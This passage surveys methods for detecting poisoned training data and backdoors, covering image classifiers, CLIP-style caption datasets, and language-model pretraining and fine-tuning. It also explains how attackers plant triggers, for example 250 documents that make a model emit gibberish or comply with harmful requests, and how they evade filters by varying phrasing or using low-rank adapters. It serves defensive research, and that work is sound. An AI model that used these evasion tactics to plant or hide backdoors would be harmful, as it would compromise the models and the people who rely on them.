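Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption tied to the attack's success, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is anything an image either has or lacks, such as a hat. Let g(k) be the average output for the given label on images with the feature, when the model has trained on exactly k other images that have it. The feature's strength is

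s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the effect of one more example. If p training images contain the trigger and each model trains on a random share α of the data, the assumption is that

s_trigger(αp) ≥ s_other(αp) + δ

for some positive δ and every other feature that p images share.

The reasoning is that a model trained without poisons does badly on triggered images and one trained with all of them does well, so the output must rise steeply at some point as poisons are added. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor than the trigger, and there would be no basis for a detector to single out the trigger instead.

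However, the rise does not always occur at αp, where the method measures it. In one test with a 5% poison rate, models trained on half the data had already fully learned the backdoor, so more poisons made no difference. The trigger's measured strength was therefore almost zero, and using it to separate poisons from clean images gave an AUROC of only 61%. Training each model on 30% of the data instead raised the AUROC to 99%.

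To measure strength without knowing the trigger, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10. From these they estimated w(z, i), the effect of including training image i on the model's output for image z. Poisons should strongly support one another, because each teaches the model the rule that makes it fit the others. The method therefore looks for the group G of p images that maximises

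Σ over z in G of (average of w(z, i) for i in G − average of w(z, i) for i outside G).

If the assumption holds and the estimates are accurate enough, the best group is guaranteed to be exactly the set of poisons. The required accuracy is high, though, because δ must exceed 2pC√e n^(1/4), where p is the number of poisons, n is the number of training images, e is the estimates' average squared error and C is an unspecified constant. For 750 poisons among 50,000 images, δ must exceed about 22,000 × C√e.

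Finding the best group is also too slow in practice, and the auditor would need to know p. Khaddaj and colleagues instead use a shortcut that the guarantee doesn't cover. They try several group sizes, start from 1,000 random groups of each size, and swap images in and out as long as this improves the total. Images that often end up in the final groups get high scores.

They tested it in eight settings, four dirty-label and four clean-label, with poison rates from 1.5% to 10%. After they removed the top-scoring 10% of the images (20% in one setting) and retrained, the models classified 83% to 85% of triggered images correctly, about the same as for clean images. In the setting where the undefended model did worst, it classified 11% of triggered images correctly, and Spectral Signatures raised this only to 13%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

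The method removes a tenth of the images, so at a poison rate of 1.5%, at most 15% of those removed could have been poisoned. It would also remove a tenth of a clean dataset, because every dataset has a strongest feature, whether or not an attacker put it there.

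## Image and caption pairs from the web: density detection and TraceGuard

Most of the detectors so far were built for images with class labels, but CLIP and similar models learn from millions of captioned web images. These collections are too large to inspect and too varied for any single reference set to match. An attacker can add a trigger to some of the images and replace their captions with ones about a target, such as cats. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) write in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* that poisoning 0.01% of the data can be enough, which may cost an attacker as little as $10 in expired domains.

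Huang and colleagues found that detectors made for labelled images often fail on image and caption pairs. Spectral Signatures searches within a class and Confusion Training compares predictions with class labels, but these pairs have neither classes nor class labels. A low loss may also be a weaker sign of poisoning. CLIP learns to match each image to its own caption rather than to the others in the batch, so poisons with the same target caption can compete with one another, which keeps their loss high. Cognitive Distillation, an older detector that looks for a small part of an image that is enough to produce the model's output, failed in only some of the tests.

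### Sparse neighbourhoods

Huang and colleagues found that poisoned images have unusually sparse neighbourhoods in the feature space of a CLIP model trained on them. To measure this, they use scores such as the simplified local outlier factor,

SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σ k-dist(q) / k-dist(o), with the sum over the k nearest neighbours o of image q.

Here k-dist is an image's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. The score is about 1 if the area around an image is as dense as the areas around its neighbours, and higher if it is sparser.

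Suppose each image has a single feature and k is 2. Five clean images lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a poisoned one lies at 10. The poisoned image's nearest neighbours are at 4 and 3, so its k-dist is 7. Those neighbours have k-dists of 2 and 1, so the poisoned image scores (7/2 + 7/1)/2 = 5.25. The clean image at 2 scores 1. An image at 120 with neighbours at 100, 110, 130 and 140 also scores 1. Images of a rare subject are therefore not suspicious just because they are far apart.

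A refined version, DAO, raises each ratio to a power based on the number of dimensions in which the data varies near that neighbour. In a plane, doubling a radius quadruples the area, so a ratio of 2 means a fourfold difference in density. In three dimensions, the same ratio means an eightfold difference.

Huang and colleagues report highly accurate detection on poisoned versions of CC3M, a public collection of about three million captioned web images. They say density scores can clean a dataset of this size within 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 processors. This excludes the much longer time needed to train the CLIP model that supplies the features.

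The method needs no clean set as long as poisons are rare. The program compares each image with the others in a random batch, and a poisoned image looks isolated because few of the others are also poisoned. At a poison rate of 10%, a batch of 2,000 would contain about 200 poisons, and a poison's 16 nearest neighbours could all be poisons too, which would make its surroundings look normal. In the researchers' tests, detection broke down at this rate when the number of neighbours, k, was 16. It recovered at k = 256, because that many neighbours must include images outside the group of poisons. An auditor who doesn't know the poison rate can't easily choose k. Huang and colleagues write in their software's instructions, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *detect-clip-backdoor-samples*, that a small clean subset "may be necessary" as a reference when the poison rate isn't low.

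### An unintentional backdoor in CC3M

Huang and colleagues also ran the detector on CC3M without adding any poison. The images with high scores included 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption about number-shaped candles. These pictures made up about 0.03% of the data, three times the share that can be enough for an attack.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues suspected that these images had accidentally created a backdoor. They searched for a pattern that would make a model match any image to the cake caption, and tested it on a public model from the open-source project OpenCLIP. The model was trained on CC12M, a larger collection of the same type. They added the pattern to ImageNet photographs and offered the cake caption as an extra class. *Detect CLIP Backdoor Samples* reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 98.8% in this test.

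The high ASR doesn't prove that the repeated cakes caused the weakness, since normally trained models can have natural triggers too. But the cakes have the structure of a backdoor attack, with hundreds of similar images paired with one caption. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) had already searched public image collections for objects that often appear with others and so could serve as triggers.

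Public data therefore can't be assumed clean, even if nobody has attacked it. A random sample of 1,000 CC3M pairs has almost a 30% chance of including at least one of the cakes. If an auditor used a sample that included one as a clean reference for other web data, a detector might treat the same cakes in that data as normal.

Many other high-scoring images were placeholders reading "this image is no longer available". They had replaced pictures at dead links, while the old captions remained. Flagging them as poison is a false alarm, but a developer would probably want to remove them anyway. Removing outliers from CC3M did not reduce CLIP's performance.

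### Checking whether the caption fits

Density detection uses only the images, but a mismatched caption, such as one about a cat under a picture of a deer, can also be a sign of poisoning. A common filter, CLIPScore, measures the similarity between the features of an image and its caption. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the scores of clean and poisoned pairs overlap substantially. Clean web captions often describe their images loosely, and some poisoned captions fit by chance.

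The CASCADE detector starts with the pairs that fit worst and treats them as known poisons. It then checks whether the captions of the remaining uncertain pairs resemble theirs, because an attacker's captions tend to mention the same target. At a poison rate of 0.5% on CC3M, CASCADE had an average false positive rate (FPR) of 5.79% at the threshold that caught every poison, so about 8% of the flagged pairs would be poisoned. An auditor couldn't find that exact threshold without already knowing which pairs are poisoned.

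CASCADE also uses conformal prediction, but its reference examples are suspected poisons instead of clean data. The guarantee therefore limits the share of poisons that CASCADE misses, not the share of clean pairs it flags. The guarantee holds only if the reference pairs are poisoned and are exchangeable with the remaining poisons. In a dataset without poison, the worst-fitting pairs would be clean pairs with bad captions.

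### How TraceGuard works

Some attacks keep every caption plausible for its image. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *TraceGuard* that a small number of poisons can change a model's behaviour only if they push it strongly enough in the same direction, so they must share some pattern. *TraceGuard* looks for traces of that pattern in six features, which it calculates with a public CLIP model before training on the suspect data.

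| Feature | What it measures | Suspicious when |
|---|---|---|
| Image-to-text support | Similarity of the caption to the captions of the ten most similar images | Low |
| Text-to-image support | Similarity of the image to the images of the ten most similar captions | Low |
| Neighbour disagreement | Difference between the pairs reached by moving to similar images and then similar captions, and those reached in the opposite order | High |
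| Support gap | How much less alike the neighbours are in one medium than in the other | High |
| Phrase frequency | Share of the dataset that contains the caption's most common phrase | High |
| Erasure gain | Increase in image-to-text support after deleting one phrase | High |

Suppose an attacker captions a beach photograph "a sunny beach with a red fire truck" and ends the captions of many other photographs with the same four words. Similar images have captions about beaches, so deleting the mention of the fire truck makes this caption fit them better. The repetition also raises the phrase frequency.

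TraceGuard combines the features into five rankings of the dataset and counts how many of them place each pair in their top tenth. It then considers removing the top 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% or more of one ranking, up to 70%. For each share p, it calculates the contrast c, the average count inside the group minus the average outside, and chooses the share that maximises

p × (c − 2), provided that c is at least 1.

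In this invented example, the average count over the whole dataset is always 0.5, because one tenth of the pairs are at the top of each of the five rankings.

| Share considered | Average count inside | Average count outside | Contrast | p × (c − 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0 | 0.32 | 3.68 | 0.084 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 0.20 | 3.00 | 0.100 |
| 20% | 1.9 | 0.15 | 1.75 | −0.050 |

TraceGuard would choose 10%. It then looks for a better group, such as all pairs containing a phrase that is common among the suspect pairs but rare elsewhere, or a few top-ranked pairs with feature values far more extreme than those of the pairs ranked just below them. It removes the qualifying alternative with the greatest contrast, or the original group if no alternative qualifies. Against MP-Nav, an attack that links one concept to another through plausible pairs, this step raised the true positive rate (TPR)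 from 5% to 100% and lowered the false positive rate (FPR) from 20% to 4%.

The five rankings are not independent evidence, because three of them use erasure gain. One odd phrase can therefore put a pair near the top of all three. If no share produces enough contrast, TraceGuard starts with the top 1%, so it has no way to leave a dataset unchanged.

### What TraceGuard found

Li and colleagues tested it on 19 attack configurations, including attacks on models that write captions or answer questions about images.

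| Detector | Average TPR | Average FPR |
|---|---|---|
| TraceGuard | 98.4% | 5.4% |
| VDC | 46.9% | 23.0% |
| CLIPScore | 36.5% | 4.6% |
| Huang and colleagues' density detector | 7.4% | 3.8% |

The density detector found 4.8% of the poisons in an ordinary patch attack while flagging 4.95% of the clean pairs, no better than chance. Its original results were much better. The original method takes its features from a model trained on the poisoned data, whereas Li and colleagues filter before that training. If they used a public encoder that had never learned the trigger, it probably would not have placed the poisons in sparse regions.

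TraceGuard's TPR was at least 90% in every configuration, but most of the pairs it removed were clean. In the patch test, the rates imply that about 500 of the 100,000 pairs were poisoned. TraceGuard removed 5,000 pairs, so about a tenth of those it removed were poisoned.

Against models trained on the filtered data, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 configurations and at most 10% in 17. ToxicTextCLIP, which poisons captions, was an exception. TraceGuard found 91% of its poisons, but the attack still succeeded about 94% of the time. In a separate test, removing all the poisons lowered that rate to 1.6%, so the 9% that TraceGuard missed were enough to keep the attack working.

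These results also depend heavily on the public encoder that supplies the features. When Li and colleagues repeated the 19 detection tests with four other encoders and the same settings, the average TPR fell to 72% and 67% with two other versions of CLIP, 63% with an OpenCLIP model and 28% with SigLIP, a similar model. An auditor without known poisons cannot directly tell which encoder will work.

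#### Different poison rates

In a further experiment, Li and colleagues varied the poison rate of four attacks and trained models under 56 conditions. They compared TraceGuard with no filtering, with removing a fixed 5% of the data, and with removing a share equal to the true poison rate. When BadCLIP++, an attack with an optimised trigger, had poisoned 20% of the data, TraceGuard removed 20.07%, including every poisoned pair. The attack success rate fell from 99% to 4%, whereas removing a fixed 5% left it at 98%.

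TraceGuard did worse at lower poisoning rates, finding none of the BadCLIP++ poisons at any of the four nonzero rates tested below 5%, although it removed 10% of the data each time. This is hard to reconcile with the main test, where it found all of the roughly 300 poisons among 100,000 pairs. The researchers drew new samples for the later experiment, which changes each pair's neighbours, so the method may be sensitive to the makeup of the dataset. TraceGuard also missed almost all BadCLIP++ poisons when the dataset contained poisons from three other attacks as well.

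An attacker who knows the method can vary the wording. In an attack on image search, using two phrasings instead of one reduced the TPR from 100% to 13% and raised the average ASR after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%, though the ASR varied widely between training runs.

### When clean sources are mixed

Li and colleagues also ran TraceGuard on data without injected poison. They ran it on CC3M and two parts of COCO separately, then on a mix with equal numbers of pairs from each of these three sources and CIRR, a dataset for image search.

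| Source | Removed when tested alone | Removed in the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 5.00% | 41.42% |
| COCO, training part | 10.00% | 7.07% |
| COCO, validation part | 5.01% | 5.73% |
| CIRR | Not tested | 25.77% |
| Whole mixture | – | 20.00% |

TraceGuard removed 5% of clean CC3M, the same share as from the CC3M data in the patch test, so here too the number of flags can't be used to detect an attack. It removed four times as much from the mixture, and about 84% of the removed pairs came from CC3M and CIRR.

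There was no outside reference set, but the sources served as references for one another. People wrote COCO's captions to describe what is visible in each photograph. CC3M's captions come from text on web pages, with names replaced by general words such as "person", and CIRR's texts describe how to change one image to get another. A CC3M photograph of a dog on a beach might have the caption "person enjoys the summer with a best friend". Within CC3M, similar photographs have similarly loose captions. In the mixture, many of the photograph's neighbours come from COCO and have captions like "a dog runs along a beach", so the CC3M caption seems to fit badly.

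Ranking can turn such a difference into many false alarms. Suppose caption similarity in two equally large sources follows bell curves of the same width, with averages two standard deviations apart. Ranking each source separately puts a tenth of each in the lowest tenth. Ranking them together puts 20% of the source with looser captions there and only 0.2% of the other.

Agreement between rankings doesn't solve this, because one difference in caption style can affect several features at once. The contrast then rises, and TraceGuard may remove more data. A phrase typical of one source can also look like an attacker's phrase, since it is common among the suspects and rare elsewhere. Even in CC3M alone, TraceGuard removed 43% of the clean pairs that were in the most suspicious tenth on three or more features.

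These errors also change the mix of training data, with CC3M's share falling from 25% to 18% after filtering. An auditor who knows where each pair came from could filter each source separately, which would avoid comparing caption styles across sources. But if an attacker supplied most of one source, the poisons would be the majority there, and the clean pairs could look unusual instead.

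## Training text for language models

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to continue text from a vast collection, most of it from the web. In fine-tuning, it learns from a much smaller set of example requests and answers, which contractors, users or other models may have written. An attacker can add poisoned samples at either stage.

Web documents and most pairs of requests and answers have no class labels, so a detector that looks for unusual members of a class has no classes to search. Checking whether an answer fits its request is also harder than checking the label on a photograph of a stop sign, since a request for a short poem has many good answers. A poisoned answer can even be fluent, accurate and relevant, because its effect on the model need not come from an error in the text.

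### How few documents are enough

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of pretraining poisoning up to then. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, followed by a trigger word and several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). A successful backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

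The attack never worked with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, it worked at every model size, although the largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success rate.

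The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, or one token in 620,000. The poison rate in the Narcissus tests on images was about 300 times as high, at 0.05%. When poison is as rare as it is in the text data, nearly every document that a detector flags is clean. The table assumes that clean documents are as long as the poisoned ones, and that a detector finds all 250 poisons with a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.01%, which few of the image detectors achieved.

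| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Clean documents | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7.1 million | 710 | 26% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155 million | 15,500 | 1.6% |

A developer who only wants to delete the flagged documents could accept a much higher FPR, but the filter must then catch enough of the poisoned documents to prevent the attack. If 100 poisoned documents are too few for an attack to work, the filter has to catch 150 (60%) when the attacker plants 250, and 2,400 (96%) when the attacker plants 2,500.

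Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that follows pretraining. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and argues that attackers' main difficulty was already getting their text into a training set.

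In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) identify public comments on web pages as one way to plant text in training data. They also developed HALFLIFE, a method for estimating how much of the planted text remains after developers collect and clean the pages.

Two other follow-ups suggest that the required number varies with conditions, though neither suggests that large models are safer. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that its attack succeeded more often as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poison depended on its size and how far its training had progressed.

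The random tokens in the 250 documents would be easy to spot. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) had already tested less obvious poisons, including some that share no words with the trigger phrase. The researchers ranked 6,970 training examples by perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is to a language model. The top 622 included 18 of the 50 poisons, about four times as many as a random selection of that size would contain. Removing those 622 examples would still leave 32 poisons in the data.

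### Borrowing a public language model

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *PKAD*, avoided the need for clean samples by using Gemma-7b, a public language model. PKAD works on texts with class labels, such as news topics, much as CLIP-Guided Defense checks the labels of images. It runs each text through Gemma and picks the layer whose features separate the classes best. The suspicion score of text x with label y is

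m(x) = d_y(x) − min d_c(x), with the minimum over all classes c,

where d_c(x) is the distance from x to the centre of class c, adjusted for how widely that class is spread. If a football report labelled "World" lies 9 units from the centre of "World" and 4 from the centre of "Sport", it scores 5. A text that lies closest to its own class scores 0.

Gemma misplaces some clean texts too, but usually by a small margin. PKAD therefore marks only the texts with the highest scores as likely poisons and treats those that score 0 as clean. It trains a simple classifier to separate the two groups, uses it to find more poisons in the whole dataset, and repeats this until the set of poisons stops changing. This second stage relies on the poisons having something in common, such as a trigger.

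At a poison rate of 2%, PKAD had an F1 of about 98% or more in seven of eight tests on two datasets. In the eighth, where the attacker rewrote texts in a different style, the F1 was 82%. After filtering, the attack success rate was at most 2.6%. The method needs data divided into classes, and Chen and colleagues leave clean-label attacks to future work.

#### When the output is free text

*Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes RFTC, a method that replaces class labels with a small public model's answers to the same requests. RFTC splits each suspect answer into sentences and checks how many of each sentence's two-word sequences also occur in the public model's answer. If any sentence has too few, RFTC treats the sample as suspicious.

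Many clean answers also differ from the public model's, so RFTC groups the suspicious answers by their vocabulary. The poisoned answers in its tests all contained the same malicious text, such as "Get out of my way!", so they formed tight groups. RFTC treats the most scattered group as clean and flags all the others.

On two collections of Chinese-English translations, RFTC caught 96% to 99.8% of the poisoned samples, with a false positive rate that rounds to 0.0%. ONION, an older filter that looks for words whose removal makes a sentence more natural, caught every poisoned sample with a rare-word trigger but also flagged 77% of the clean samples in one collection and 85% in the other.

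RFTC suits translation because two good translations of a sentence share many words. With poetry, the first step would mark nearly everything as suspicious, since two good poems on the same subject may have almost no words in common. An attacker could also vary the malicious text to break up the tight groups. If the clean answers marked as suspicious fall into more than one group, RFTC flags some of them even when the data contains no poison.

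#### NETE

Peng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Samples Detection Based on Perturbation Discrepancy Consistency in Pre-trained Language Models*, propose a detector, NETE, that needs neither classes nor a second answer. It hides about 10% of a text's words, has a public model fill the gaps, and repeats this around 50 times. A language model such as GPT-2 then computes how probable the original and each altered copy are. The main quantity is

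d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃),

where p(x) is the probability of the original text and the x̃ are the altered copies. NETE also adjusts d for how much the copies' probabilities vary, and flags the text if the result is low. (The caption of the paper's overview diagram has the rule the wrong way round.)

One of the paper's clean sentences is "Not one politician has died from the virus." Its words fit together well, so replacing some of them makes the sentence less probable. If its log probability falls from −40 to an average of −52, d is 12. The attacker's version, in the style of Shakespeare, is "The virus hath not killed a politician." This sentence is already improbable, so replacing words lowers its probability only a little. If its log probability falls from −70 to −74, d is 4.

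Peng and colleagues tested NETE on restaurant and business reviews, offensive posts and fake news about Covid-19. The table gives its AUROC for four kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | Covid-19 news | Offensive posts | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Added sentence | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Unusual grammar | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Poetic style | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

NETE beat the five other methods that use neither clean samples nor the poisoned model, but even an AUROC of 0.96 is too low when poisons are rare. If the scores of clean and poisoned texts follow bell curves of the same width, catching 95% of the poisons would mean flagging about 20% of the clean texts at an AUROC of 0.96, and about 76% at 0.75. Without clean texts, an auditor also has no reliable way to choose the score above which a text is flagged.

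Legitimate writing in an unusual style would probably cause false alarms too. A collection that mixes modern reviews with real Elizabethan verse contains many improbable sentences that no attacker wrote. Pretraining data would also require too much computation, since making 50 altered copies of each of 155 million documents would mean scoring nearly eight billion texts.

### SafeTune and poisoned circuit designs

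A detector can check more in code than in ordinary prose, because a program can analyse the code's structure. *SafeTune* (Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues, 2026) deals with models that write hardware code, which describes a digital circuit. A poisoned sample pairs a request containing a trigger with a circuit containing a hardware Trojan, which is hidden logic that misbehaves under rare conditions. The circuit can still pass ordinary tests.

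SafeTune examines the data without running any of the circuits. It turns each request into 1,024 numbers and uses a set of decision trees to estimate a risk score from them. The trees learn from scores based on warning signs such as Trojan-related words and odd numerical conditions. SafeTune also rewords each request several ways and keeps the rewording with the lowest risk score. For the code, it builds a graph of how data flows between the circuit's parts. A graph neural network then estimates the probability of a Trojan, and SafeTune discards the sample if this probability exceeds a threshold.

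Once the model is in use, a separate step rewords users' requests to try to remove a trigger. The table shows the attack success rate with each part of the defence.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | CodeLlama-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 96% |
| Cleaning the training data | 91% | 94% |
| Rewording users' requests | 37% | 40% |
| Both | 33% | 37% |

Cleaning the data hardly helped, and nearly all of the improvement came from rewording requests to a model that already had the backdoor. The models' ability to write correct circuits stayed about the same. Rezakhani and colleagues do not report the filter's true or false positive rates, so it is unclear whether the filter missed most of the poisons or found most of them and left just enough for the attack to work.

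SafeTune assumes that the auditor has no trusted clean dataset, but its graph network has to learn from examples of both harmless and Trojan circuits. In the experiment, these examples came from the same collection as the data under inspection. The researchers had also expanded 70 Trojans into 2,500 samples, so variants of the same Trojan may have appeared in both the training examples and the inspected data. An auditor whose circuits differed from the training examples would also face a domain gap.

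### Poisons that look like ordinary answers

In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (September 2026), Furukawa and Oprea tested filters against an attack in which one contributor to a shared fine-tuning set submits examples that make the finished model more likely to reveal other contributors' data. The poisoned examples look like normal material for the set's subject, mathematics, and contain no harmful or garbled text.

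The researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones. Three anomaly detectors for text, CVDD, DATE and SIK, learned what was typical of the data and flagged the most unusual 2%, a share chosen to match the true poison rate. The researchers also used a language model to judge each example on criteria such as relevance, safety and privacy. The table gives the F1 score for each method, where 1 is perfect.

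| Method | Requests only | Answers only | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0 | 0.378 | 0.139 |
| DATE | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |
| SIK | 0 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Language-model judge | – | – | 0.024 |

Five of the ten combinations found no poisons. The best, CVDD on the answers, found 39% of them, and 37% of the examples it flagged were poisons. This is far better than chance, but it would leave about 60 poisons in the data, and the attack already worked with 50. With 50 poisons, one model reproduced 8.8% of the other contributors' questions almost word for word, compared with 2.4% without poisoning. The judge found only 4% of the poisons because it was looking for faults that they didn't have.

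DATE found 40% of the distinct poisoned requests, but only one in fifty of the requests it flagged was poisoned. If it flagged about 100 requests, it found two of roughly five distinct poisoned ones. Most of the poisoned requests must therefore have been duplicates, which the researchers removed before running the detectors. Counting repeated requests might have worked better than looking for unusual ones, at least until an attacker varied the wording.

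This evidence comes from one attack on one dataset, and none of the three anomaly detectors was designed to find poisoning. But PKAD and RFTC would also have little to detect, since these examples have no wrong labels and no shared malicious sentence.

### Using the model before fine-tuning as the reference

A developer who fine-tunes a public model still has the original. Comparing the two models can reveal that fine-tuning introduced something harmful, even if the individual examples look harmless. The comparison doesn't identify which training samples are poisoned.

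#### CANARY

Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, compares the internal features of the two models on 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts. The score for prompt x is

S(x) = ‖F(h_tuned(x) − h_base(x))‖²,

where h_tuned(x) and h_base(x) are the features that a middle layer of each model computes, and F is a filter. The filter uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the features as a combination of a few simpler ones, and drops those that mainly reflect writing style. A high average score means that fine-tuning changed the model in some way other than its style.

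Parekh fine-tuned small models on medical advice, some of it harmful. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, CANARY separated contaminated models from clean ones almost perfectly (AUROC 1.000) when only 1% of the examples were harmful. Methods that examined the model's answers detected nothing until 7.5% were harmful. With SmolLM2-1.7B, where the scores of clean models varied much more, CANARY's AUROC was about 0.82 at 5%.

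It was also only 0.82 to 0.86 when Parekh fine-tuned Qwen with a low-rank adapter, which limits how much the model can change. Parekh treats this as a way for an attacker to evade the audit, but developers routinely use such adapters to save memory and computing time, and both models in the SafeTune experiments had one.

In the near-perfect result, the gap between clean and contaminated scores grew only from 3.3 standard deviations with 1% harmful examples to 3.7 with 20%. Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable share assumes that this gap grows in proportion to the contamination, so something other than the contamination may have contributed to it.

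CANARY needs no labelled examples of harm, but the auditor does need models fine-tuned on data known to be clean. CANARY's alarm threshold is two standard deviations above those models' average score. Fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona caused no false alarms, but a harmless dataset could still cause one if it changes the model more than the clean comparison data did.

#### Localize-and-Detect

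In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) look for attacks in which a whole task acts as the trigger. For example, one of their poisoned models mentioned Guatemala in 87% of its short poems. The auditor does not know the task or the planted text, and needs only the outputs of the two models, including their next-token probabilities.

The first stage runs prompts from 141 tasks through both models. At each position in a text, it compares their probabilities for the next token using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

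D = ½ KL(p_tuned ‖ m) + ½ KL(p_base ‖ m), where m = ½ (p_tuned + p_base).

KL is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so D is 0 when the two models agree. The program averages D over each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

For each of these tasks, the second stage collects 90 answers from each model and searches for words and phrases that the original model never uses. It reports poisoning if one of them appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers.

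Sun and colleagues poisoned 108 versions of Llama-3.1-8B with 10 to 50 examples each, alongside 1,000 clean ones. The method named the right task for 56 of them. Only 53 of the attacks had worked, meaning the planted text appeared in at least 60% of answers, and the method caught 45 of those. The researchers point out that this overlap is partly due to their using the same 60% threshold to define a successful attack and to trigger a detection.

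#### How harmless fine-tuning causes false alarms

The method also flagged one of 30 clean models. This model had learned to summarise dialogues, among other harmless tasks, and the phrase "make sure" appeared in 74% of its summaries but in none of the original model's. The program can't distinguish this pattern from the appearance of Guatemala in the poems. Another clean model, fine-tuned to write sentences from structured data, used the word "record" in almost every answer. If one model in a hundred were poisoned, only about a fifth of the alarms would be correct at a false positive rate of one in 30.

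Comparing a model with the original prevents many more false alarms. When Sun and colleagues ran the second stage without this comparison, the program flagged 96 of 430 checks on clean models, because some phrases are common in a task. With it, the program flagged none. But the comparison does not reveal which of the model's new behaviors came from an attacker.

Training on clean examples can also hide an attack. When the researchers spread the clean examples over 40 or 100 tasks instead of 20, the poisoned task usually dropped out of the top three, because fine-tuning on the clean examples had changed other tasks more. Checking more tasks would find it again, but would also raise more false alarms. When the program tested all 141 tasks, it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models.

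When an alarm is correct, the developer can search the training data for the reported phrase. But both audits depend on a trustworthy original model. If an attacker had planted a backdoor during pretraining, as in the 250-document experiments, both models could contain it and the comparison might show no difference.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) used about 800 backdoored models to test what an auditor can do with neither the training data nor a trusted original, knowing only which behaviour to worry about. The researchers included the real trigger in a list of some 24,000 candidates, and trying them one by one exposed it wherever the backdoor worked well. But three methods that had to construct the trigger themselves never found it.

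## Nine detectors on the same poisoned images: a 2026 comparison

Published results for different detectors are hard to compare because researchers test them on different attacks, poison rates and networks. Yang and colleagues ran nine detectors on the same poisoned datasets. Seven use clean reference images, while SPECTRE and FLARE do not. The team's own method, SCR (Semantic Counterfactual Residualization), is one of the seven and did best by a wide margin.

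### How SCR works

SCR starts with an ordinary model trained on the suspect data. It tries to rebuild the features hᵢ of each suspect image from the features cⱼ of clean images in the same class, by finding weights αⱼ that

minimise ‖hᵢ − Σ αⱼcⱼ‖² + λ Σ αⱼ², with every αⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ αⱼ = 1.

The λ term penalizes mixtures that rely on a single clean image. The remainder, rᵢ = hᵢ − Σ αⱼcⱼ, is the part of hᵢ that the mixture can't reproduce.

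This invented example from the speed-limit class uses two features, darkness and the yellow square. Two clean reference images have features (0, 0) and (10, 0), so every mixture of them lies on the line between these points. For simplicity, λ is 0.

| Suspect image | Features | Best mixture | Remainder | Length of remainder | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, ordinary | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
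| Clean, slightly yellow | (9, 1) | (9, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, extremely dark | (16, 0) | (10, 0) | (6, 0) | 6 | 0 |
| Poisoned, by day | (2, 5) | (2, 0) | (0, 5) | 5 | 5 |
| Poisoned, at dusk | (7, 5) | (7, 0) | (0, 5) | 5 | 5 |

The extremely dark photograph has the longest remainder because neither reference image is that dark. But the two poisoned images have the same remainder, and SCR looks for this kind of agreement. In each class, it fits the remainders with a mixture of two bell-shaped clouds,

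p(r) = (1 − w) N(r; 0, I) + w N(r; u, I).

One cloud is centred on zero and represents images that the references explain well. The other is centred on an unknown shift u and contains a share w of the images. In the example, the best fit is u = (0, 5). An image's score is the component of its remainder r along u, which is (u/‖u‖) · r.

Harmless variation can also produce a shared shift, so SCR examines only classes whose shift is unusually strong. The strength in class c is U_c = ‖u_c‖/√d, where d is the number of features. SCR then computes

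Z_c = (U_c − median of all U) / MAD,

where MAD is the median distance of the classes' strengths from their median. It scores the images of a class only if Z_c is above 10.

The last step sets the threshold from the scores of the n clean images in the class, each rebuilt from the others:

threshold = m + tσ√(1 + 1/n),

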